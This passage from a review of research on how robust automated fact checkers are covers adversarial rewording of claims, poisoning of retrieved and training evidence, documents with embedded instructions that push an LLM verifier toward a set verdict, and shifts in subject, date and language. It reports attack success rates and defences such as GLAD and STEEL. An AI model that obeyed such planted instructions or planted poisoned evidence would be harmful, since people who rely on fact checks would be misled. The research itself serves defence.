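To check that the rewritten claims were valid, an annotator read 690 of them, 30 for each of the 23 techniques, with the gold evidence but without the original claim. Of the 450 claims from the 15 techniques that the researchers kept, 406 (90.22%) had the same verdict as before, 7 (1.56%) had the opposite verdict, and 37 (8.22%) had a verdict that was impossible to determine.

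Much of the random-technique result holds despite these figures. RoBERTa lost 17.9 points on FEVER, and valid claims would still account for about eight of those points even if it had failed on every invalid one. The result for Llama 3 on FEVEROUS is weaker, because invalid claims could explain its whole loss of 8.5 points.

The most-damaging-version result is less secure because the attacker chooses among 15 versions. If each version had an independent 9.8% chance of being invalid, the share of claims with at least one invalid version would be

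1 − 0.902¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

The attacker's selection also favours versions whose meaning has changed, since these are more likely to draw a different verdict. The annotator checked a random sample, not the versions the attacker selected. Worst-case accuracy on valid claims is therefore probably higher than 0.127 to 0.164, but nobody has measured by how much.

One of the paper's ten examples of a successful attack relies on a labeling error in FEVER. FEVER labels as false the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, but the gold evidence describes it that way, so the verifier was right to accept the rewritten claim.

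Vague rewording can also remove the details needed to find the evidence. One false FEVEROUS claim says that the Malaysian plover incubates its eggs for 50 days. The rewritten version says only that "the species" does so for about a month and a half. A reader with the gold evidence, which gives about 30 days, can still refute this, but a reader without it can't tell which species the claim is about. The annotator had the evidence, which may be why 28 of the 30 vague claims passed the check. Missing the plover shouldn't count as a retrieval error, because the claim doesn't name it. A good fact checker would answer "not enough information", but these verifiers didn't have that option.

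Fine-tuning was not the main cause of the losses. Llama 3 without fine-tuning did about as badly, falling on FEVER from 0.893 to 0.771 with a random technique and to 0.153 in the worst case. Leite and colleagues tested only small verifiers and no defences. A larger model might recognise the rhetoric more often, but larger models could also write more effective attacks.

### False documents among the evidence

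Evidence poisoning puts misleading documents where the retriever will find them, without changing the claim. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes two early studies. In 2022, Du and colleagues expanded a fact checker's collection with articles written by Grover, a language model built to generate disinformation. Accuracy fell further as they added more articles, and claims without enough evidence were especially vulnerable. Abdelnabi and Fritz used small language models to rewrite evidence or invent support for a claim. The invented support could mislead verifiers about both false claims and claims that had been neither confirmed nor refuted.

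Such attacks are affordable. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could insert content into widely used web datasets and Wikipedia snapshots for under $60.

A system that breaks a claim into questions and searches for each one is harder to mislead with a single false story. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) reports a test on two such systems, DEFAME and InFact. At a poisoning rate of 8%, an older attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded 57.4% of the time against a simple fact checker, 42.4% against DEFAME and 45.3% against InFact.

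The new attack in the paper removes much of this protection by planting evidence for the separate questions. It works out what to plant from the fact checker's justifications, which also help readers check its verdicts. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack succeeded 42.4% of the time against DEFAME and 46.0% against InFact, about nine points more than PoisonedRAG at the same rate.

### How a 2026 model responds to false documents

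Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested the 2026 models GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 638 claims about politics, science, health and other subjects. Each claim came with three documents, and the researchers replaced none, one, two or all three with false ones. They placed the false documents directly in the evidence, so the test measures how the models respond to such documents after retrieval, not how easily an attacker could get a page into real search results.

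The study compared four verification methods. With Direct, the model makes one judgment on all the documents. RAFTS first builds arguments for and against the claim. SAFE splits the claim into separate facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The verdicts used five labels ranging from true to false, plus a sixth for uncertain cases.

Two of the four attacks used documents that a language model had invented. A third changed a decisive fact, such as a name, date or dose, in a real article. The fourth inserted instructions for the model to ignore other evidence and return a particular verdict. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy, in per cent, under the last two attacks.

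| False documents among the three | Direct | RAFTS | SAFE | STEEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 51.7 | 49.2 | 53.9 |
| 1 altered article | 38.7 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 32.9 |
| 2 altered articles | 33.2 | 7.1 | 11.0 | 17.1 |
| 3 altered articles | 18.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1 with instructions | 40.9 | 22.3 | 27.1 | 52.5 |
| 2 with instructions | 7.5 | 17.1 | 13.2 | 53.3 |
| 3 with instructions | 1.9 | 14.6 | 2.8 | 42.8 |

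Accuracy was only about 50% even without an attack, because an answer of "mostly false" counts as wrong when the label is "false". Wang and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives partial credit for nearby ratings. With one altered article, RAFTS lost about four-fifths of its accuracy but only a quarter of its partial-credit score, which fell from 82.5 to 61.4, so many of its verdicts probably moved to a neighbouring rating. Answering "half true" is a less alarming error than reversing the verdict completely when two unaltered documents are contradicted by a third.

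With three false documents, no genuine evidence remains, so a verifier that follows its evidence will return the wrong verdict. It can be right only if it recognises the documents as suspicious or relies on what it learned in training. The conditions with one or two false documents therefore better test how the model weighs conflicting sources.

The more elaborate methods did not protect against altered articles. When one article was false, Direct had the highest accuracy with both models, at 38.7% for GPT-5.4 and 39.2% for DeepSeek. Averaged over all methods and numbers of false documents, accuracy was lowest with altered articles, at 19.4%, compared with 24.3% and 25.9% for the two kinds of invented document and 29.6% for embedded instructions. An altered article keeps the style and apparent source of the real one, so a filter that looks for badly written or unfamiliar text may miss it.

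Embedded instructions work because an LLM receives its task and the untrusted documents as one stream of text, as Wei, Hu and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026). When two of three documents contained such instructions, the Direct method was right 7.5% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 37.8% of the time with DeepSeek.

STEEL was an effective defence against this attack, but it did not protect against altered facts. With GPT-5.4, it lost almost nothing when one or two documents contained instructions, and 11 points when all three did. Wang and colleagues attribute this resistance to stages that detect text resembling instructions and keep the final decision separate from the raw documents. With DeepSeek and clean evidence, STEEL was about as accurate as Direct (52.5% and 52.7%) but used modestly more tokens per correct verdict (2,890 instead of 2,000).

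### False evidence in the training data

An attacker can also corrupt the evidence used to train the verifier. Qazi and colleagues studied this on two datasets of real claims, RAWFC (three possible verdicts) and LIAR-RAW (six). For every training claim, they had the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 write five fluent sentences supporting a wrong verdict. These sentences made up 3.1% of RAWFC's training evidence and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW's, but as much as 35.2% of the retrieved passages, because they closely matched the claims.

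The verifier, a BERT-type network called DeBERTa, then received clean evidence at test time. Its F1 still fell by up to 46.9% on LIAR-RAW, from 0.280 to 0.148, and by up to 15.2% on RAWFC. Each figure comes from a single training run, but F1 also fell by about half in five further runs on LIAR-RAW. The result applies to a fine-tuned verifier that learned from false evidence, and it doesn't show how one false page affects an LLM while it checks a claim.

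Qazi and colleagues propose a filter called GLAD, which keeps the ten least suspicious of 20 retrieved sentences. It combines two signals:

suspicion = 0.5 × (distance in meaning from the other sentences) + 0.5 × (isolation in vocabulary)

The filter measures distance in meaning using the retriever's embeddings. To measure how isolated a sentence is in vocabulary, it sorts the sentences into three groups by the words they use. A sentence scores high if it lies far from the largest group or belongs to a small one. The table compares GLAD with two earlier filters by average F1 over five runs, with two different retrievers.

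| Dataset and retriever | Clean training evidence | Poisoned, no filter | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GLAD | GLAD on clean evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.236 | 0.270 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 | 0.137 | 0.239 | 0.269 |
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.507 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.562 |

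On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the lost F1. On RAWFC, the poisoning did so little harm that the differences between the filters are hard to distinguish from variation between runs. GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the false sentences, while RAGDefender removed only 27% to 38%. RAGDefender's rate was far below the 94% detection accuracy in its developers' tests, where the planted text was less natural.

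GLAD barely lowers performance when there is no attack. The largest drop on clean evidence was 0.012, less than the variation between runs, so a developer could leave it on permanently.

The filter's weakness is that it assumes most retrieved sentences are genuine. If an attacker supplied most of them, a lone true sentence would look out of place. Qazi and colleagues also did not test the filter against an attacker who knows about it and writes sentences to match the real evidence. They consider this test the most pressing next step.

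### True documents that answer a different question

Checking documents for errors won't help if a document is accurate but misleading. For example, a system checking the claim that Acme's founder was born in France might find an accurate page saying that Acme's first director was born there. If the system overlooks the difference between founder and director, it will support the claim.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, tested this kind of error in question answering, not fact checking. They took questions from four benchmarks and wrote similar ones with different answers. They then let a search agent find added documents that correctly answered the similar questions. In one example, an agent looking for the official Best Picture winner found an accurate text about the film the presenters had announced first, and answered with that film.

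Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across three models and four benchmarks. The table shows the results on XBench, where accuracy fell the most. The last column gives the share of answers that matched the similar question instead of the one the researchers asked.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Answer to the similar question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3 | 52.0 | 27.0 |
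| GPT-5 mini | 65.0 | 52.7 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 71.0 | 7.7 |

Gemini may have been relatively robust partly because it rarely opened the added documents. In a check of 100 questions, extracts from these documents appeared in the search results every time for both Gemini and Tongyi, but Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in two. On another benchmark, the added documents raised Gemini's accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case Gemini used the nearby answer as a clue to the right one. Filtering out all such documents would therefore sometimes remove useful evidence.

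As a defence, Zhang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to keep the question's exact conditions in view and state what each piece of evidence supports. On XBench, this lowered the share of responses that answered the similar question from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added documents rose by only 1.7 points, to 53.7%, so the model evidently often replaced one wrong answer with another. When no documents were added, the instruction did not reduce accuracy, which was 64.3% compared with 64.0% without the instruction.

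### True documents from only one side

An attacker can also flood a collection with accurate arguments for one position. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested this by planting documents that used real sources to argue for one side of 210 controversial questions. These questions have no generally accepted answer, so the results concern the slant of an answer, not the accuracy of a verdict. Two annotators checked 252 of the 588 planted documents and judged that the sources supported the claims in all 252.

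A language model then rated each answer as favourable (+1), neutral (0) or unfavourable (−1), and the researchers averaged the ratings. When Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, wrote the answers, the average moved steadily with the share of planted documents among those on the topic:

| Planted share | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
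| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Meta, also leaned toward the position in the planted documents. The researchers had told the models to answer only from the retrieved documents, which limited how far they could correct an imbalance.

Their defence balances the retrieved documents without trying to identify the planted ones. A small classifier sorts the documents by stance, and the system passes the model two in favour, two against and one neutral. The prompt also warns the model that its material may be unbalanced. At the highest planted share, this moved Claude's average from +0.373 to +0.024 when the planted documents supported the position, and from −0.325 to +0.019 when they opposed it. The warning alone only moved the averages to +0.256 and −0.291, because it doesn't add the missing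 arguments.

The classifier adds about 1.5% to the time needed for an answer on a graphics card and 16% on an ordinary processor. For a fact checker, lost accuracy could be a bigger problem than the delay. If the first 20 results contain too few documents on one side, the system looks for more among the next 30. That makes sense for a controversial question. But when good evidence clearly refutes a claim, the system would still look for more documents that support the claim, and might return pages that an attacker had planted.

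## Tests on unfamiliar subjects, later events and other languages

A fact checker can also fail without an attack, because the claims it receives differ from the ones its developers used to build it. Researchers call this distribution shift. It can come from a new subject or writing style, events after the model's training ended, or another language.

Both the retriever and the verifier can fail on a new subject or style. The retriever does worse when claims and evidence use different words. For example, a social media post such as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis" shares almost no vocabulary with a scientific abstract about sea ice. The verifier does worse if it has learned which claims were usually false in its training data, or if it has learned a convention for "not enough information" that the new dataset doesn't follow.

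Later events mainly cause problems for the verifier. A retriever can find last week's news if somebody keeps its collection up to date, but a language model's training text stops at a certain date, so what the model learned from it may contradict newer evidence.

In a new language, the retriever has to match text that was rare in its training data, and the verifier has to interpret that text. There may also be little evidence in that language.

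### Nine models on four datasets

The broadest test of subject and style is *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, which Usmanova and colleagues published in August 2026. They compared nine models on AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER. The models were a random guesser, two versions of logistic regression (a simple non-neural classifier) using word counts, two fine-tuned transformers, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and two systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The competition systems were AIC CTU, which won, and SANCTUARY, which they call the runner-up, although HUMANE took second place in the official ranking.

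The logistic regression models and the fine-tuned transformers took only the claim as input, but they were trained on each dataset's own training claims. Llama and the competition systems had no such training on SciFact or the climate datasets. The table shows macro-F1 for the main models.

| Model | Input | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | none | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
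| Logistic regression (TF-IDF) | claim | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | claim | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | claim | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | claim, BM25 passages | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| SANCTUARY | claim, own search | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AIC CTU | claim, own search | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

SANCTUARY was by far the best on SciFact. On ClimateCheck it did slightly worse than guessing, and classifiers that were given no evidence scored about twice as high. Both datasets were new to SANCTUARY, so an unfamiliar subject does not always cause failure.

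The ClimateCheck scores of the systems that read evidence are uncertain. Macro-F1 should equal the average of the F1 scores for the separate verdicts, but in the paper that average is 0.51 for SANCTUARY, against a reported macro-F1 of 0.31, and 0.41 for AIC CTU, against a reported 0.29. One set of figures must be wrong. Logistic regression scores higher than both systems either way, but on the higher figures, BM25 passages slightly raise Llama 70B's macro-F1 instead of lowering it.

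### Why climate posts were so hard

Part of the claim-only models' success came from clues in the dataset. Logistic regression that read only the claim beat random guessing by 27 points on ClimateCheck, compared with 6.5 on SciFact. Some of these clues may come from repeated claims. The study lists 7,675 claims for ClimateFEVER, but that dataset has 1,535 claims with five evidence sentences each, which makes 7,675 claim-evidence pairs. The 3,199 claims it lists for ClimateCheck are probably pairs too, since the 2026 edition has only 958 claims. If pairs with the same claim ended up in both the training and test sets, a claim-only model could have recognised test claims from training.

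The search results count less against neural methods than the verdict results do. The table gives recall at 5 before the slash and recall at 20 after it.

| Retriever | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.126 / 0.126 | 0.217 / 0.805 | 0.080 / 0.207 | 0.138 / 0.343 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.077 / 0.169 | 0.650 / 0.680 | 0.116 / 0.260 | 0.193 / 0.303 |
| AIC CTU | 0.075 / 0.079 | 0.731 / 0.745 | 0.102 / 0.123 | 0.243 / 0.345 |

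In the first five results, both neural systems beat TF-IDF on the three datasets that were new to them. They lost only on AVeriTeC, the dataset their developers built them for, so unfamiliarity can't explain that loss. A likelier cause is that Usmanova and colleagues scored AVeriTeC with the competition's old word-overlap measure, which favours retrievers that match words, such as TF-IDF.

The TF-IDF scores on SciFact also look odd, because TF-IDF found more of the gold evidence at ranks 6 to 10 than at ranks 1 to 5. A good ranker puts its best matches first, so a fault in this baseline may have exaggerated AIC CTU's lead.

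The researchers suggest that AIC CTU did badly on ClimateCheck because its index suits AVeriTeC's 33,000 web documents but not ClimateCheck's 394,000 abstracts. But Karpukhin and colleagues used dense search on 21 million passages, so size alone is not an obstacle. AIC CTU also found nearly as much gold evidence in its first five results as SANCTUARY did. Yet when the researchers scored the final evidence by AVeriTeC's old method, SANCTUARY got 0.46 and AIC CTU got zero. Something probably also went wrong after the search, which would be a fault in AIC CTU's setup rather than a weakness of neural networks.

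Poor search can't fully explain the wrong verdicts either. On ClimateCheck, BM25 passages lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 53.9% to 34.5%. Replacing them with gold evidence added 15 points, compared with 14 to 22 across the study, but the resulting accuracy of about 50% was still lower than with no evidence. The model evidently had trouble relating informal posts to scientific abstracts even when it had the right ones.

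Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did better. On the 55 ClimateCheck claims mentioned earlier, it was right 69.1% of the time with no evidence, 60.0% with TF-IDF passages and 70.9% with gold evidence. Compared with no evidence, the bad TF-IDF passages led to five fewer correct verdicts, and gold evidence led to only one more. The weakness of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, explains some of the poor results, but even a 2026 model did better with no passages than with bad ones.

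Doubtful labels also limit the scores. Two Claude models classified 40 errors sampled from all four datasets, and both attributed 38% of them to annotation mistakes or debatable cases. One debatable case was a sarcastic post saying that scientists had proved global warming was "fake news". The researchers therefore treat score differences of less than about five points as unreliable.

### Moving a verifier between datasets

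Researchers can test the verifier alone by supplying the evidence. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, trained RoBERTa on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. Even when they chose the best of the other datasets for training, macro-F1 was on average 20.8% lower than after training on the target dataset.

Scores varied widely around the average. After training on FEVER, RoBERTa scored 0.56 on SciFact, slightly better than the 0.54 it reached after training on SciFact's own 868 examples. On PubHealth, a set of health claims, it scored 0.72 after training on PubHealth's own examples but no more than 0.22 after training on any other set. PubHealth's evidence consists of judgments by journalists, and only 4% of its claims have the label "not enough information", compared with 26% in FEVER. Moving a verifier between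 these two datasets therefore changes the type of evidence and the mix of verdicts as well as the subject.

Training on FEVER's artificial claims helped models check real ones, mainly because FEVER has so many claims. When Pan and colleagues cut every training set to 800 examples, models trained on real claims did slightly better on other real claims than models trained on artificial ones.

### Claims about later events

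*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 25,000 claims by quarter, from the start of 2020 to March 2026. Many of the claims include images or videos. Because fact-checkers rarely publish verdicts on true claims, language models wrote corrected versions of about half the claims. Each claim has a rating from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (acceptable), with 0 for not enough information. The error is the squared difference between the system's rating and the correct one, so completely reversing a verdict gives an error of 4, and always answering 0 gives an error of about 1.

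Without web search, every model's error was higher on claims from after its cutoff date, when its training text ended. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Error also rose on claims without images or videos. The models have different cutoff dates, so harder claims in recent quarters are unlikely to explain the rise.

Web search restored much of the better models' lost accuracy. On claims from the first quarter of 2026, it lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.45 to 0.18 and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 0.63 to 0.28. GPT-4o's error hardly changed (0.83 and 0.84). The search tool had to exclude pages published after the claim. Even the best result, 0.18, is equivalent to completely reversing one verdict in 22 and getting the rest exactly right.

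A claim with a recent date may not be new to the model. One claim from December 2025 was about an English town cancelling its fireworks for a walrus, which the town had done in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a Senate run for 2028, which a model can refute from his birth year and the minimum age for senators. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* reports that six models could produce much of the fact-checkers' evidence from memory for 17% to 29% of 901 claims from late 2025.

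The researchers then ran the models with web search. On the claims that memory didn't cover, accuracy was significantly lower for four of the six models, and macro-F1 was 2 to 11 points lower. GPT-5.2 fell from 0.58 to 0.53 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.61 to 0.50. On 154 claims that were new to all six, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.56. Both groups of claims came from the same months, so this comparison isolates the effect of memory better than a split by date. The remembered claims may still have been easier in other ways, for instance because more had been written about them.

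Some earlier studies found no drop in accuracy after the cutoff, possibly because the models answered selectively. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly on claims about later events, but it gave a verdict on only 917 of 1,970 of them. Abstaining is reasonable for a fact checker, but it means that the accuracy figure covers fewer than half of these claims.

### When memory and evidence disagree

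Adding evidence helps only if the model gives it the right weight. The model should change its verdict when its memory is wrong and the evidence is right, and keep it when the reverse is true. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in seven models.

They first asked each model for verdicts on 10,866 claims from fact-checking datasets several times without evidence, and counted it as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. If the verdict was wrong, they supplied the gold evidence. If it was right, they supplied a false version of the evidence, in which GPT-4o had swapped an important name or reversed the meaning. Two rates summarise the results:

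- correction rate = share of wrong verdicts that the model corrects after reading true evidence
- persistence rate = share of right verdicts that the model keeps after reading false evidence

The difference between how often true evidence corrects a model and how often false evidence misleads it is

margin = correction rate − (1 − persistence rate)

A model that always accepts the text it is given has a correction rate of 1 and a persistence rate of 0, so its margin is 0. A model that never changes its answer also has a margin of 0.

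To test the models on later events, the researchers took 3,995 claims from Wikipedia's news pages for 2024 and 2025. They then gave each model true evidence for the claims it had first judged wrongly. The table shows results for verdicts in which the model was confident, in per cent, and the margin in percentage points.

| Model | Persistence, older claims | Correction, older claims | Margin | Correction, later events |
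|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7 | 40.8 | +12.5 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.6 | 29.8 | −19.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 24.7 | −35.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0 | 30.8 | −39.3 | 94.8 |

No model corrected even half of its confident errors on older claims, and false evidence often overturned confident verdicts that were right. Qwen3 32B judged 88% of the older claims correctly from memory, without evidence, compared with 64% for DeepSeek-V3. But after seeing false evidence, each model judged about 45% of all the claims correctly.

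The high scores of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 on later events are hard to interpret because all 3,995 claims are true, so a program that accepted every claim would get a perfect score. Llama's low persistence suggests that it accepts claims too easily, although it also failed to correct most of its older errors. Sun and colleagues conclude that models generally learn new facts more readily than they correct existing errors. But many of the older claims are false, so some models may just be better at accepting true claims than at rejecting false ones. Testing the models on false claims about later events would distinguish the two explanations.

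To help models choose between memory and evidence, the researchers let each one answer from whichever source gives more stable answers. They ask for the probability p that the claim is true K times without evidence and K times with it. For each set of answers they compute

D = H(average p) − average H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain a single answer is. D is 0 if every answer is the same and grows as the answers disagree. Suppose the model says 0.9 twice without evidence, but 0.1 and 0.9 with it. D is then 0 without evidence and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 with it, so the method uses the verdict from memory. In general it does so if D without evidence is lower by at least 0.06 to 0.08, a threshold set on separate data.

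In tests with equal amounts of correct and incorrect evidence and K = 5, this method had the highest accuracy for four of six models. Its lead over the next best method was 6.6 points for Mistral 7B but only 0.1 for GPT-4o mini. It needs ten answers per claim instead of one, and a stable answer can still be wrong, because a model can repeat an outdated fact every time.

### Other languages

*X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021), the main early test, contains 31,189 claims in 25 languages, none of them English. It uses seven ratings and has three test sets: one from the same languages and fact-checking sites as the training data, one from new sites in the same languages, and one in new languages. The best model, a multilingual version of BERT that read search snippets, had a macro-F1 of 0.42 on the first set and about 0.16 on the others. A model that read only the claim did almost as well on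 all three sets.

Part of the problem was that the model received only snippets of web pages as evidence. In 100 Hindi examples, the snippets were enough to judge the claim only 45% of the time, while the full pages would have been enough 83% of the time.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SEEK*, tested that idea with fine-tuned language models and full pages. Their method looks for places where a page changes topic, so that it can cut the page into coherent passages. At each gap between sentences, it averages the embeddings of the three sentences before the gap (l) and of the three after it (r), and computes

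shift = 1 − cosine similarity of l and r

It smooths these values and cuts the page where they are in the top 5%. The table shows macro-F1 for the fine-tuned Llama model.

| Evidence | Familiar sites | New sites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search snippets | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| CONCRETE, a cross-lingual retriever | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Full pages, fixed-size passages | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
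| Full pages, cut by topic | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Full pages greatly improved results on familiar sites, though some of this gain may come from fact-checking articles among the pages that reveal the verdicts. With fixed-size passages, full pages did not improve results for new languages.

The biggest drop, from 0.67 to 0.41, came from moving to new sites in familiar languages. Claims in new languages usually also come from new sites, so the language itself probably explains at most the further drop to 0.30. Fact-checking sites use different rating scales, and a model that has learned how one site uses "mostly true" may misjudge claims from another.

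### Weak models or scarce evidence

A model given the correct evidence in each language does not have to search for it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small 2024 models 190 claims per language with the matching fact-checking articles. GPT-4o mini had already removed sentences that revealed the verdict. The table shows accuracy in per cent, including a test with machine-translated claims.

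| Model | English | German | Greek | Romanian | Greek claims in English | Romanian claims in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 70.5 | 24.7 | 17.9 | 64.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 63.7 | 46.8 | 34.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 |

Shah counted only "refuted" as a correct answer, so the scores measure how often a model gives that verdict. Llama's 70.5% in German corresponds to 134 answers counted as correct, though only 109 of the 190 claims are labelled "refuted". The claims also differ between languages. The low scores in Greek and Romanian therefore only suggest that small models have trouble in these languages even with good evidence. The translation results are more convincing because they concern the same claims, and Llama refuted more than twice as many after translation into English.

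*XFEVER* (2023) translates FEVER's claims and evidence into Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese. A model's results can then be compared across languages on the same claims and evidence, apart from translation errors.

Large recent models seem to have a different problem. The table gives the *VeriTaS* results for early 2026 in English and other languages, with and without web search. The results are squared errors, so lower is better.

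| Model | No search, English | No search, other | Search, English | Search, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.450 | 0.455 | 0.172 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.604 | 0.648 | 0.268 | 0.279 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.678 | 0.710 | 0.261 | 0.393 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.237 | 0.354 |

Without search, each of the four models did about as well in other languages as in English. With search, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 improved much more in English, so they probably have trouble finding or using pages in other languages rather than understanding the claims. Claude and Gemini showed no such difference, so a general shortage of evidence outside English can't explain the gap. However, these results come from single runs. The benchmark's other languages also include widely used ones such as Spanish and Hindi, so evidence may still be scarce in smaller languages.

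### What helps

**More varied training data** helps most when it resembles the claims the system will check. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, adding a small number of claims from the target dataset substantially improved RoBERTa's performance. If no labelled claims exist, a program can generate them. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that training on generated claims achieved 90% of the performance of the best scientific fact checkers. Training on many kinds of error also helps with new material. In *InFi-Check* (2026), it raised a Qwen model's average score on six benchmarks from 72.5% to 83.7%, although the task was to check machine-written text against documents.

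Adding training data can also make a model worse. When Gupta and Srikumar added 12,311 English claims from PolitiFact to X-FACT's training data, macro-F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on familiar sites and dropped slightly on the other two test sets. They suspect that the added claims were too political. Multilingual training data worked better in *FactNet* (2026). On seven X-FACT languages, a model trained on claims in ten other languages had a macro-F1 0.06 to 0.09 higher than one trained on machine translations into the test language. In Arabic, for example, the scores were 0.44 and 0.35.

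Lu and Setiawan trained on older numerical claims from QuanTemp++ and kept 710 later ones for validation. Only 5.5% of those, about 39 claims, were true, which is too few to tell whether a verifier still recognises true numerical claims that are newer than its training data.

Adapted retrievers have a mixed record. *CONCRETE* (2022) introduced a retriever to improve fact checking in unseen languages, but the retriever did worse than ordinary search snippets in tests by Kumar and colleagues. Splitting pages by topic helped more reliably in new languages, raising scores from 0.22 to 0.30 with Llama, but only from 0.23 to 0.24 with Gemma.

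**Larger general models** usually perform better when the subject, date or language changes. In the Llama 3 family, the margin of correction over being misled was negative for the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and rose to 0.50 for the one with 70 billion. Size alone doesn't determine performance, since Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had about the same error as GPT-5.2 on the early 2026 claims in *VeriTaS* when both could search (0.36 and 0.35).

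*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses a model's internal state to rank outdated facts above current ones. It ranks a pair correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure falls only to 84% when the developer knows the model's cutoff date to within a year. A fact-checking system could use this signal to decide when to search instead of relying on its own answer, but the published result concerns stored facts, not verdicts on claims.

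## Observation of fact checkers in public use

The tests described so far mostly used claims with a known verdict and models that stayed the same throughout. Studies of fact checkers in public use usually have neither, because nobody has settled the right verdict on a post that appeared an hour ago, and companies change their products without notice. After a July 2026 test described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had produced bad AI summaries. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates summaries for those queries, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. However, these studies cover the claims people actually doubt and the products they use, and some record how users respond.

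### Notes written by a language model

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, users write short notes, with sources, about posts that may mislead. Other users rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since July 2025, outsiders have also been able to connect AI programs that write notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran such a program from November 2025 to January 2026. It worked as follows:

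1. X made a post available once enough users had flagged it as possibly misleading.
2. Grok 4 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, searched the web and X for evidence.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note. It passed over 29.0% of the posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% because there was too little evidence.
4. GPT-5-mini wrote the note, and the program checked its links, its length and whether it sounded opinionated.

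The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's algorithm gives each rater a number, or factor, based on past ratings. In practice it follows political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right. The algorithm predicts each rating as

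rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's factor × note's factor)

The last term captures approval that depends on political leaning. A note that pleases only one side gets a large factor of its own but a low helpfulness score, which determines whether X displays it.

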